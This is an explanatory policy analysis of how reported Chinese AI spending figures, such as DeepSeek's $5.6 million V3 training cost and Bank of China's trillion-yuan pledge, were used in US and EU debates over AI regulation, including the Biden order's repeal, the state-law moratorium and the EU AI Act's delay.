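Three bills on AI in elections had seemed the most likely to pass. The first would have banned deceptive AI content about federal candidates, the second would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and the third would have created voluntary guidelines for election offices. Schumer called them among the Senate's "highest priorities", according to Jalonick, and the Rules Committee approved all three the day the roadmap was released. None passed the full Senate. Republican opponents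 of the first two objected mainly that they would restrict political speech, which was unrelated to Chinese spending.

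## DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, January 2025

The $150 billion, the $1.4 trillion and Schumer's $50 billion made Chinese AI look very well funded. In January 2025 a Chinese figure alarmed Americans because it was so small. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had spun off in 2023, put the cost of training its V3 language model at $5.576 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models. Officials and executives soon cited the company's success as a reason to build faster and, in some cases, to regulate less. Others had drawn the same conclusions from the much larger figures.

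### How DeepSeek arrived at the number

DeepSeek published the cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which came out with the model in late December. It multiplied the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China.

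| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which makes the model a usable assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the total is equivalent to about 57 days of continuous work.

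The number of GPU hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the size of the model and its training data, and predicted about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* even found it puzzling that the run had cost so much, because the chips had worked well below their theoretical speed. An American company also trained a capable model in a similar number of hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released later in 2025 that is smaller than V3.

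DeepSeek warned that the cost excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes.) The method also leaves out costs not mentioned in the warning. Hourly rent covers a share of the chips' purchase price only for the duration of the run, and it doesn't cover researchers' salaries or the work of gathering and cleaning data. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. If they earned an average of $100,000, a year's payroll would be $15 million, nearly three times the published training cost.

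### V3's cost and R1's fame

DeepSeek became famous for R1, which it released on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek built it by training V3 further. Journalists often reported V3's cost as R1's. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, a Fortune article, wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 "for less than $6 million" and that R1 had come out in December, which was true of V3. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* also gave the $6 million figure for R1.

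DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1 at that point, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it owned. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that the company released its first estimate, $294,000, in an article in the journal Nature in September 2025. According to the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total of 147,000 chip-hours, at $2 each, comes to $294,000. This estimate again leaves out earlier work, including experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

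By DeepSeek's method of calculating costs, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.87 million, so the journalists who reported that R1 cost $6 million were close by coincidence. The more serious mistake was comparing the cost of a final training run with an American company's total spending.

Even comparisons with single American models exaggerated the gap. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which implies that each of those cost about $280 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little less than a fifth as much. Amodei also rejected the claim that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions".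 He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and considered V3 roughly in line with that trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei did not publish Sonnet's exact cost, but he accepted the $5.6 million figure for the sake of argument.

### What the chips cost

Patel and colleagues published the best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's total hardware on January 31. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the others were presumably H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China. They estimated capital expenditure on servers at $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

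The public part of SemiAnalysis's report does not show how the firm counted the chips or what prices it assumed. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gave a different server figure from the same report, $1.3 billion, so either SemiAnalysis revised its estimate or the newspaper made a mistake. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading, so counting all of them as an AI research expense overstates the cost of that research.

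Amodei put the price of 50,000 such chips at about $1 billion. This supports the order of magnitude but isn't independent evidence, because he took the number of chips from press reports and said he could not be certain of it.

The estimates of $1 billion or more are consistent with the $5.6 million figure. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days, if all of them were as fast as the H800. A company also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving its users. DeepSeek's hardware spending was therefore probably at least a hundred times the published cost of V3, but it was still small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a year that the largest American technology companies were each investing.

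### Which decisions came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its training cost |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 21 | Trump announces the $500 billion Stargate project |
| January 23 | Trump signs a new AI order |
| January 27 | Nvidia's share price falls about 17 percent |
| February 11 | Vice President Vance speaks at the Paris summit |

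The main loss for safety policy was the revocation of Biden's October 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the repeal ended this requirement. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, so he had decided on it before DeepSeek published any cost for V3. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's actions and justifies this with complaints about diversity programs, inflation, immigration and climate policy. It does not mention China.

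Stargate was also under way before the alarm. It was a new company through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to build data centers in the United States. At the announcement, transcribed in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that ten buildings were already under construction in Texas. In December, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had promised Trump $100 billion. Like the headline figures for Chinese guidance funds, the $500 billion announced for Stargate was at least partly a target. Trump said the company "will invest" at least that much, while Son described $100 billion to start with and "a goal of making $500 billion" within four years. Trump named China as a competitor, but only in general terms.

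The January 23 order told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered the new policy. It also called for an AI action plan within 180 days, as Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) reported. The market shock came too late to influence the order but early enough to influence the plan. President Biden's last major tightening of chip export controls also came before the shock.

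The V3 report was public from late December, but investors did not react strongly until a month later, after DeepSeek had released R1 and its app had topped Apple's download chart. On January 27 Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). The cost figure probably mattered because R1 had convinced people that V3, the model it was built on, was good.

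### What people concluded

The investors who sold Nvidia shares expected AI companies to need fewer of its chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Fortune that investors thought a company could be "a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains". If so, he said, spending ten times as much to stay at the frontier might not be worth it, but nobody knew.

Trump drew a similar but more cheerful conclusion that evening in a speech to House Republicans, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents. He described a "much less expensive method of AI", which he said was good "because you don't have to spend as much money". He doubted whether the reports were true, and called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries". Just before discussing DeepSeek, he had boasted of revoking Biden's "destructive" AI regulations, but he did not present DeepSeek as the reason. When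 a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and again welcomed the lower cost, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used DeepSeek to argue against a safety measure, Biden's executive order on AI. In a post that day, he wrote that R1 showed "the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO", which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quoted the post and also reported DeepSeek's low cost. Sacks based his argument on R1's performance and did not mention the $5.6 million figure.

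The claim about China was wrong because, as Meyer pointed out, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Recorded Future counted 302 generative AI services that had registered with the Chinese authorities by January 2025. Its analysts thought the rules probably slowed public product releases but were unlikely to hold back research on the most advanced models. DeepSeek had caught up in a country that regulated AI, so it is a poor example of what companies can achieve without rules.

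If an American startup had trained V3, Biden's order would not have slowed it either, because the startup would not have had to report anything. The order's reporting duty for general-purpose models began at 10^26 computing operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that V3's training took about 2.9 × 10^24, or about 3% of that threshold.

Export controls divided people more than regulation did. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the American company Scale AI, wrote that the United States should "race faster" and "tighten export controls on chips". Amodei also wanted tighter controls. He argued that access to millions of chips would decide who built much more powerful systems in 2026 or 2027, and that the controls could keep China from getting that many even if they had not kept DeepSeek from getting tens of thousands. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US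 export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently.

This disagreement depends partly on how many chips DeepSeek had. Scarcity is a good explanation for its efficiency if it had only the 2,048 chips in its report, but if it had 50,000, Amodei was right that it was not much more constrained than its American rivals. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought it was too early to judge. He told Fortune that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

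Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut off all AI collaboration between the United States and China, the conservative media group MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported. The bill would have added restrictions on American companies and researchers. Hawley and supporters of export controls shared Sacks' concern about China but wanted the government to intervene more, at least in trade and research.

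Most of the advice on infrastructure was to keep building. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected pressure for more federal spending on AI research and infrastructure. Sacks made the case for American data centers on television the next day, in an interview covered by Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Trump's policy was less consistent. He promised tariffs on imported chips in the same speech that welcomed cheap AI, and Trager said the tariffs would make the data centers much more expensive.

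The Paris summit two weeks later, which France called the AI Action Summit, was the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Vance spoke after the market shock, so DeepSeek could have influenced his speech, but the position he took on regulation was already in the January orders.

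### Why opposite figures supported the same advice

The argument for faster development because China spends huge sums on AI assumes that spending produces capability. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost seemed to show that China could build capable AI without spending much. People can't consistently argue both that China will win because it outspends America and that spending hardly matters.

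The two figures are compatible, however, if the worry is how capable Chinese AI will become, because that depends on both how much China spends and how much capability each dollar buys. If DeepSeek needs less money than expected to build a capable model, there is good reason to be more worried about what China could do with a large budget. Chinese state institutions announced very large sums for AI that same month.

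For similar reasons, cheaper training need not reduce demand for data centers. In Amodei's simplified example, a $10 million model can do 40 percent of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60 percent. An innovation that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 60 percent for $50 million. Amodei expected companies to spend the $50 million they saved on a better model, because better models were worth so much more. So far companies have behaved as he expected. By May 2025, Recorded Future was citing a projection of more than $320 billion in American AI capital expenditure for the year, and spending rose again in 2026.

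It is harder to argue for lighter rules from a low cost figure. The best argument is that a follower can match the leader for less money, because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments and shown what is possible. Sacks put the American lead over China at three to six months, so a safety rule that delayed each American release by three months would use up at least half of it. But the rule that Trump had just revoked required companies to report test results, which need not delay a release.

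A lead is also less valuable when a rival can catch up quickly. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. Cheap training lets more companies and governments build powerful models, including dangerous ones, which strengthens the case for testing. But it also makes rules harder to design, since a threshold like Biden's would miss a capable model trained with little computing power.

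Amodei's essay contains the most serious reply to Abiri. If AI systems can help build better AI systems, a country with a lead of a few months at the right time might make that lead permanent, so even a short delay could have very serious consequences. We can't judge how likely this is from a $5.6 million training run or a trillion-dollar fund, because it depends on how AI research develops.

The figure made little difference to the policies that some of the people involved supported. Amodei had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before the market shock, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before V3 existed. Wang said DeepSeek was a wake-up call for America but added that it "doesn't change the strategy".

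## The trillion-yuan announcements and the attempt to stop state AI laws, 2025

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek's low training cost unsettled investors, Chinese state institutions began announcing large sums for AI. Bank of China promised the industry at least 1 trillion yuan ($137.5 billion) of financial support, and two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan fund to buy stakes in AI companies. In March, officials announced a national venture capital fund that they hoped would attract nearly another trillion yuan. In May, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters often said America had to beat China, usually without needing to say how much China was spending.

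### Bank of China's trillion

Bank of China is a state-controlled commercial bank, separate from the country's central bank, the People's Bank of China. In a filing for its Hong Kong shareholders, it described the plan as more than 1 trillion yuan in "specialised financial support" for the AI supply chain over five years. That averages more than 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) a year.

Some news outlets described the bank's plan as government spending. Wccftech reported that China had pledged 1 trillion yuan in "new funding", although it also quoted the bank's own description. ForkLog's headline was *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*, but the text of the article named the bank.

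A bank mostly provides credit, so any subsidy is the difference between its interest rate and the rate the company would have paid elsewhere. If companies borrowed the full trillion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate, they would save 10 billion yuan a year, or about $1.4 billion. The total benefit is hard to calculate because companies that could not have borrowed without the plan would gain more than that, but it is much smaller than the announced trillion yuan.

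Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports an outstanding credit balance of more than 400 billion yuan to companies in the AI supply chain at the end of June, and about 82 billion yuan in equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. The page is undated, but its exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar suggests 2025. Much of the 400 billion was probably lent before the plan began, because the balance includes all unpaid loans, whenever the bank made them. Otherwise, the bank would have reached 40 percent of its five-year total in about five months.

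A trillion yuan is also a fairly standard pledge for Bank of China. In May 2026 it promised the biomedicine industry at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026).

### The 60 billion yuan AI fund

The national AI fund is smaller but entirely for AI. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) reported from an official news conference that the industry and finance ministries set it up jointly. The fund buys shares in young companies. Wang says it was created a few days after Washington tightened semiconductor export controls in January 2025.

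Zhang (2025) reported that the AI fund's only limited partner, the third phase of the Big Fund for semiconductors, supplied all 60 billion yuan of the fund's capital. Adding the AI fund to the Big Fund therefore counts that money twice. Spread evenly over the AI fund's 13-year horizon, the capital comes to about 4.6 billion yuan a year, or a little over $600 million.

By late 2026 the government had published very little about where the money went. On October 19 Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, told a news conference that the fund had invested in a number of good projects. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a comparison of state funds' AI deals, pointed out that Wei gave no recipients or amounts. Caixin's report on the news conference, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), also included Wei's figure for the core AI industry's output in 2025, which was more than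 1.2 trillion yuan. By that broad measure, China had passed its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early.

The best-documented investment is in DeepSeek, which took its first outside money in 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote in May that "the check came from the Chinese government" and named the Big Fund as lead investor. But Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), summarizing The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, put the state's final share of the first round at 2 percent. The national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. The reported percentages imply that the round raised about 50 billion yuan, so the national AI fund seems to have been the only state investor. Company records gave it about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Fortune was right that money from the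 Big Fund was involved, if only indirectly, but overstated its importance.

The fund may still have more influence than its stake suggests. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless the company went public sooner.

The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan by October, and the state's share rose to 27 percent, or about 28 billion yuan. The AI fund again put in only 1 billion. Most of the rest of the state's money came from state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Life, which belonged to neither of the funds announced in 2025. Counting only the 60 billion yuan AI fund would therefore miss more than nine tenths of state support for DeepSeek.

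### The venture fund and its hoped-for trillion

The third announcement was of a national venture capital guidance fund. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and hoped to mobilize 1 trillion yuan from all sources. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) used the smaller amount in its headline when the fund opened on December 26. Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025) used the larger amount in its headline but also reported the government's contribution.

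The larger figure had been circulating since March, when the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, announced that China would "invest" 1 trillion yuan in robotics and other technology. But the text of IFR's *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) says that officials expected to attract nearly that much from local governments and private investors over 20 years. In February 2026 a senior Chinese science ministry official also used the target as the fund's size, describing a fund with an estimated total scale of 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

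The money passes through three levels. A national company finances three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong coast, and these finance sub-funds or invest directly. Zhitongcaijing (2025) reported that ten of the 20 years are for investing and ten are for selling the stakes. At least 70 percent of the capital is for early-stage companies.

The size of the three regional funds is uncertain. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put them at over 50 billion yuan each, while Ouyang's *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025) gave 50 billion for all three together. Wang found registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each. Ouyang's total is probably a mistake, since even at Wang's lowest figure the three funds would total about 90 billion.

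Officials planned more than 600 sub-funds, averaging at most 1 billion yuan each. Six hundred sub-funds of that size would hold 600 billion yuan. To reach a trillion, the regional funds would need either many more sub-funds or about 400 billion yuan of direct investments, which is far more than their own capital.

No official has published what share of the fund will go to AI. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists AI among several fields, including biomedicine, aerospace and quantum technology. If AI received 23 percent, as it did in Beraja and colleagues' broad count of earlier guidance funds, the central government's 100 billion yuan would provide 2.3 billion yuan a year for AI over the ten-year investment period. Even the full trillion would provide only 23 billion yuan a year, or about $3 billion.

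By March 2026, the Beijing regional fund had made its first payment and signed contracts for four sub-funds and one company, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds* (2026). Wang later counted more than 25 signed deals across the three regions. At the launch, the regional funds had announced that they intended to invest in 49 sub-funds and 27 projects. There is no public total for the money paid out.

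| | Bank of China plan | National AI fund | National venture fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline amount | 1 trillion yuan | 60 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| Instrument | Mostly credit | Equity | Equity; 100 billion from the central government, the rest a target |
| Period | 5 years | 13 years | 20 years, 10 of them for investing |
| Share for AI | All, defined broadly | All | Unpublished; perhaps a quarter |
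| Yearly average for AI | 200 billion yuan, repayable | 4.6 billion yuan | 2.3 billion yuan from the central government |
| Known progress | 400 billion yuan credit balance, partly older loans | At least 2 billion yuan, in DeepSeek | More than 25 deals signed |

Some of the investment that the table counts as equity is closer to a short-term loan. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for going public. In about two thirds of cases, Wang reports, the founder is also personally liable. Foreigners mistake some of this funding for patient, state-style investment.

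### What companies were spending

Together, the two equity funds would supply about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) a year of central government money for AI. Alibaba alone planned to spend nearly 130 billion yuan a year on cloud and AI hardware from 2025 to 2027, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The same article cites a forecast that China's large technology companies and its three state-owned telecom carriers would invest 490 billion yuan ($68 billion) in AI in 2025.

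Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites a higher forecast from Bank of America that AI capital expenditure in China might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year. The South China Morning Post had reported in June that the bank expected up to 400 billion yuan of it to come from government investment. If that was right, the state was spending far more on AI infrastructure than the two equity funds could supply, and the small yearly averages in the table, which reflect only the value of those announcements, should not be taken as a limit on Chinese state support.

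American companies were expected to spend much more than either forecast for China. Reuters reported that expected capital expenditure for 2025 averaged $94 billion each for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, or $282 billion in total. That is nearly three times the higher forecast for China, although it includes some spending that was not for AI. The consultancy Bain expected annual AI spending in the United States for the rest of the decade to be about five times the higher 2025 forecast for China.

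The Reuters column blamed the gap on conditions in China. Chinese businesses had been slow to buy cloud services, price wars kept profits low, and officials were warning companies against following the crowd. Export controls also forced companies to use weaker chips and buy more of them for the same result. So anyone arguing in 2025 that China was outspending America would have had to use figures selectively and avoid comparing them with American ones.

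### The laws the moratorium would have stopped

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing existing or new laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and some criminal laws.

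Few of the existing laws dealt with the most serious risks. Colorado's law, signed in 2024 but not yet in force, would require developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Other states had laws against sexual or political deepfakes, and Tennessee protected musicians against imitations of their voices. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and no state had a law in force that required the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes.

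California and New York were preparing such laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of danger. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June, and Governor Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The moratorium would have prevented both states from enforcing these duties until 2035.

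Both laws mostly require companies to keep records and file reports, which takes staff time but need not delay a release. This matters because the China argument depends on rules slowing American developers down. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed was stricter and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The case for one set of rules

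Supporters also had an argument for the moratorium that did not depend on China. State legislators had introduced around a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a company that sold software nationally might have to satisfy fifty different laws. A startup might not be able to afford the lawyers that a large company could hire for this. The strictest state could also set the rules for everyone, since companies don't train a separate model for each state. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, compared the moratorium with the 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access.

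The worry about compliance costs was reasonable. Colorado's governor had signed the state's AI law with reservations, and in August 2025 legislators delayed it until June 2026. But a count of bills exaggerates the burden, because most bills never pass and many concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes or the state's own use of AI.

Opponents mainly objected that Congress was offering nothing in place of the state laws. The House provision would have left companies with almost no rules specific to AI, rather than a single federal standard. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress to drop it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called ten years far too long for a technology changing this fast, and proposed a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. He opposed the moratorium while also taking the rivalry with China seriously enough to support stronger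 export controls.

### Why the Senate removed it

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to take the moratorium out of the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep it. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests. Two days earlier, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying that the new wording still did not protect the people who most needed protection. Cruz no longer had enough votes to keep the moratorium, and he voted to remove it too.

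The budget procedure allowed Republicans to pass the bill without Democratic votes, but only if each provision directly affected federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore made the ban on state AI laws a condition of federal broadband funding. Senators from rural states now had to consider whether their voters would lose internet connections because their state legislature had passed a law on deepfakes.

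More basically, Republicans disagreed about who should make the rules. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the moratorium, partly because they believed states should govern themselves. Blackburn wanted Congress to protect children and creative workers before it stopped Tennessee from doing so. Josh Hawley, who had proposed cutting off AI collaboration with China after DeepSeek's success, also opposed the moratorium because he distrusted large technology companies.

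None of them had to deny that China was a dangerous rival. Neither that belief nor an accurate figure for Chinese spending would settle whether Tennessee may protect its singers.

### From the action plan to the December order

Three weeks later, on July 23, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money and to avoid funding states with "burdensome" ones. It added that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. The plan also contained safety measures, including research on how to interpret and control AI models, government testing of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

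In November, Republican leaders in the House tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Trump supported them, writing in a post on November 18 that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". This second attempt failed in early December, again largely because Republicans in Congress and in the states objected.

Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on December 11 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center construction and the state's own purchases of AI.

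A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained valid unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. The order could still discourage legislators who feared a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

### How often the figures appeared

Four texts set out the policy in 2025: the House provision, the AI Action Plan, Trump's November post and the December order. The Action Plan and the post name China, but none of the four gives a figure for Chinese spending. The House provision mentions no foreign country. The order refers only to "a race with adversaries for supremacy", and the money it mentions is trillions of dollars of investment in the United States, which it presents as an achievement. As in Trump's first term, the administration argued that lighter rules would protect a lead the United States already had.

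At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on May 8, two weeks before the House vote, the arguments about competition with China concerned speed, capability and market share, and did not depend on how much China was spending. Cruz, who chaired the hearing, contrasted American freedom with European regulation and warned that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that America's lead over China was not large, that complying with fifty sets of rules would be very difficult, and that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

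Companies had already made their case to the White House, which asked for advice on the action plan early in the year. OpenAI's March submission came closest to an argument based on Chinese spending. Among China's advantages, OpenAI listed an authoritarian state's power to gather resources quickly, including the "enormous sums" needed to develop its own chips, but it gave no figure. The next advantage it listed was American state law, which it said would help Chinese developers because states could enforce it more easily against American companies. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

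The point about enforcement has some merit, since a state can hardly fine a company with no office or assets in America. But Chinese companies also had safety rules at home, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a startup as small as DeepSeek was in 2025 would have been exempt from them.

Google also asked for federal preemption, mainly to avoid a patchwork of state rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic did not ask for preemption, but it did ask for government testing of models, tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. All three companies wanted the government to help build AI faster in America, but they disagreed about the state laws.

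These examples do not show how often such figures were cited across the whole debate. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and some of them may well cite Bank of China's trillion or the venture fund's target. Supporters of lighter rules had inflated figures available, such as the Lexington Institute's $2.8 trillion, but the politicians and companies with the most influence on the moratorium did not rely on them.

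In August 2025, after the Senate vote, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favored light national rules. In November an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal framework. That month Leading the Future also chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group said state laws like his would cause America to lose jobs and its lead in AI, an argument that did not depend on how much China spent.

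## Investment comparisons and the loosening of AI rules in Europe, 2018 to 2026

While American politicians who wanted lighter AI rules in 2025 mostly talked about keeping a lead, European officials have talked about catching up. Since 2018 they have compared Europe's AI investment with that of two rivals, the United States and China. In 2024 the European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act, a broad law whose duties depend on how risky an AI system is. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, six days before the first of those duties were due to start.

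### The figures for 2016

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in 2018. The strategy puts private AI investment in 2016 at €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion in Asia, and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission took these figures from McKinsey's *Digitization, AI, and the future of work* (2017), a briefing note for an EU summit, and converted them from dollars.

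McKinsey called this "external" investment, a term that normally covers money from outside investors but not a company's spending on its own research. The label is probably wrong, because the figures for the three regions add up to $26 billion to $39 billion, the total McKinsey had published a few months earlier for all corporate AI investment in 2016. Technology giants such as Google and Baidu accounted for most of that, largely through their own research. So the comparison mainly showed that Europe had no such company.

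McKinsey's later estimates support the earlier ranges as a rough measure of Europe's position. They put Europe's share of the world's venture and corporate AI funding at 11 percent in 2016 and about the same in 2018.

The evidence on China was much thinner. McKinsey's figure was for Asia as a whole. The Commission wrote separately that China was making "massive investments", but its footnote mentions only a €1.7 billion technology park in Beijing. By the Commission's own estimate, public and private AI research in the EU came to €4 billion to €5 billion in 2017 alone. (That estimate was rough too. It assumed that AI took the same share of all European computing and communications research, about 13 percent, as it did of the Commission's own budget for that field.)

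Some press coverage made Europe look far worse. In The Irish Times' *EU needs to spend €20bn a year to compete on AI*, Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip compared €400 million in the EU with €12 billion in Asia. AP's *EU Wants 28-Nation Bloc to Invest $24B in AI* correctly reported corporate investment of up to $4 billion in the EU, against $12 billion in Asia. The €400 million figure seems to be missing a zero, which turned a threefold gap into a thirtyfold one.

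The Commission used the comparison to call for more public and private investment, totalling at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. It did not ask for lighter rules, and the same strategy promised ethics guidelines and guidance on who is liable for defective AI products.

Two years later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reused the 2016 figures and wrongly described them as public and private investment. It also gave only one number for each region, taking the top of the range for Europe and the bottom for Asia and North America. This made North America's investment look slightly less than four times Europe's, when comparing the same end of each range gives five to six times. Understating the gap weakened the Commission's case for more investment.

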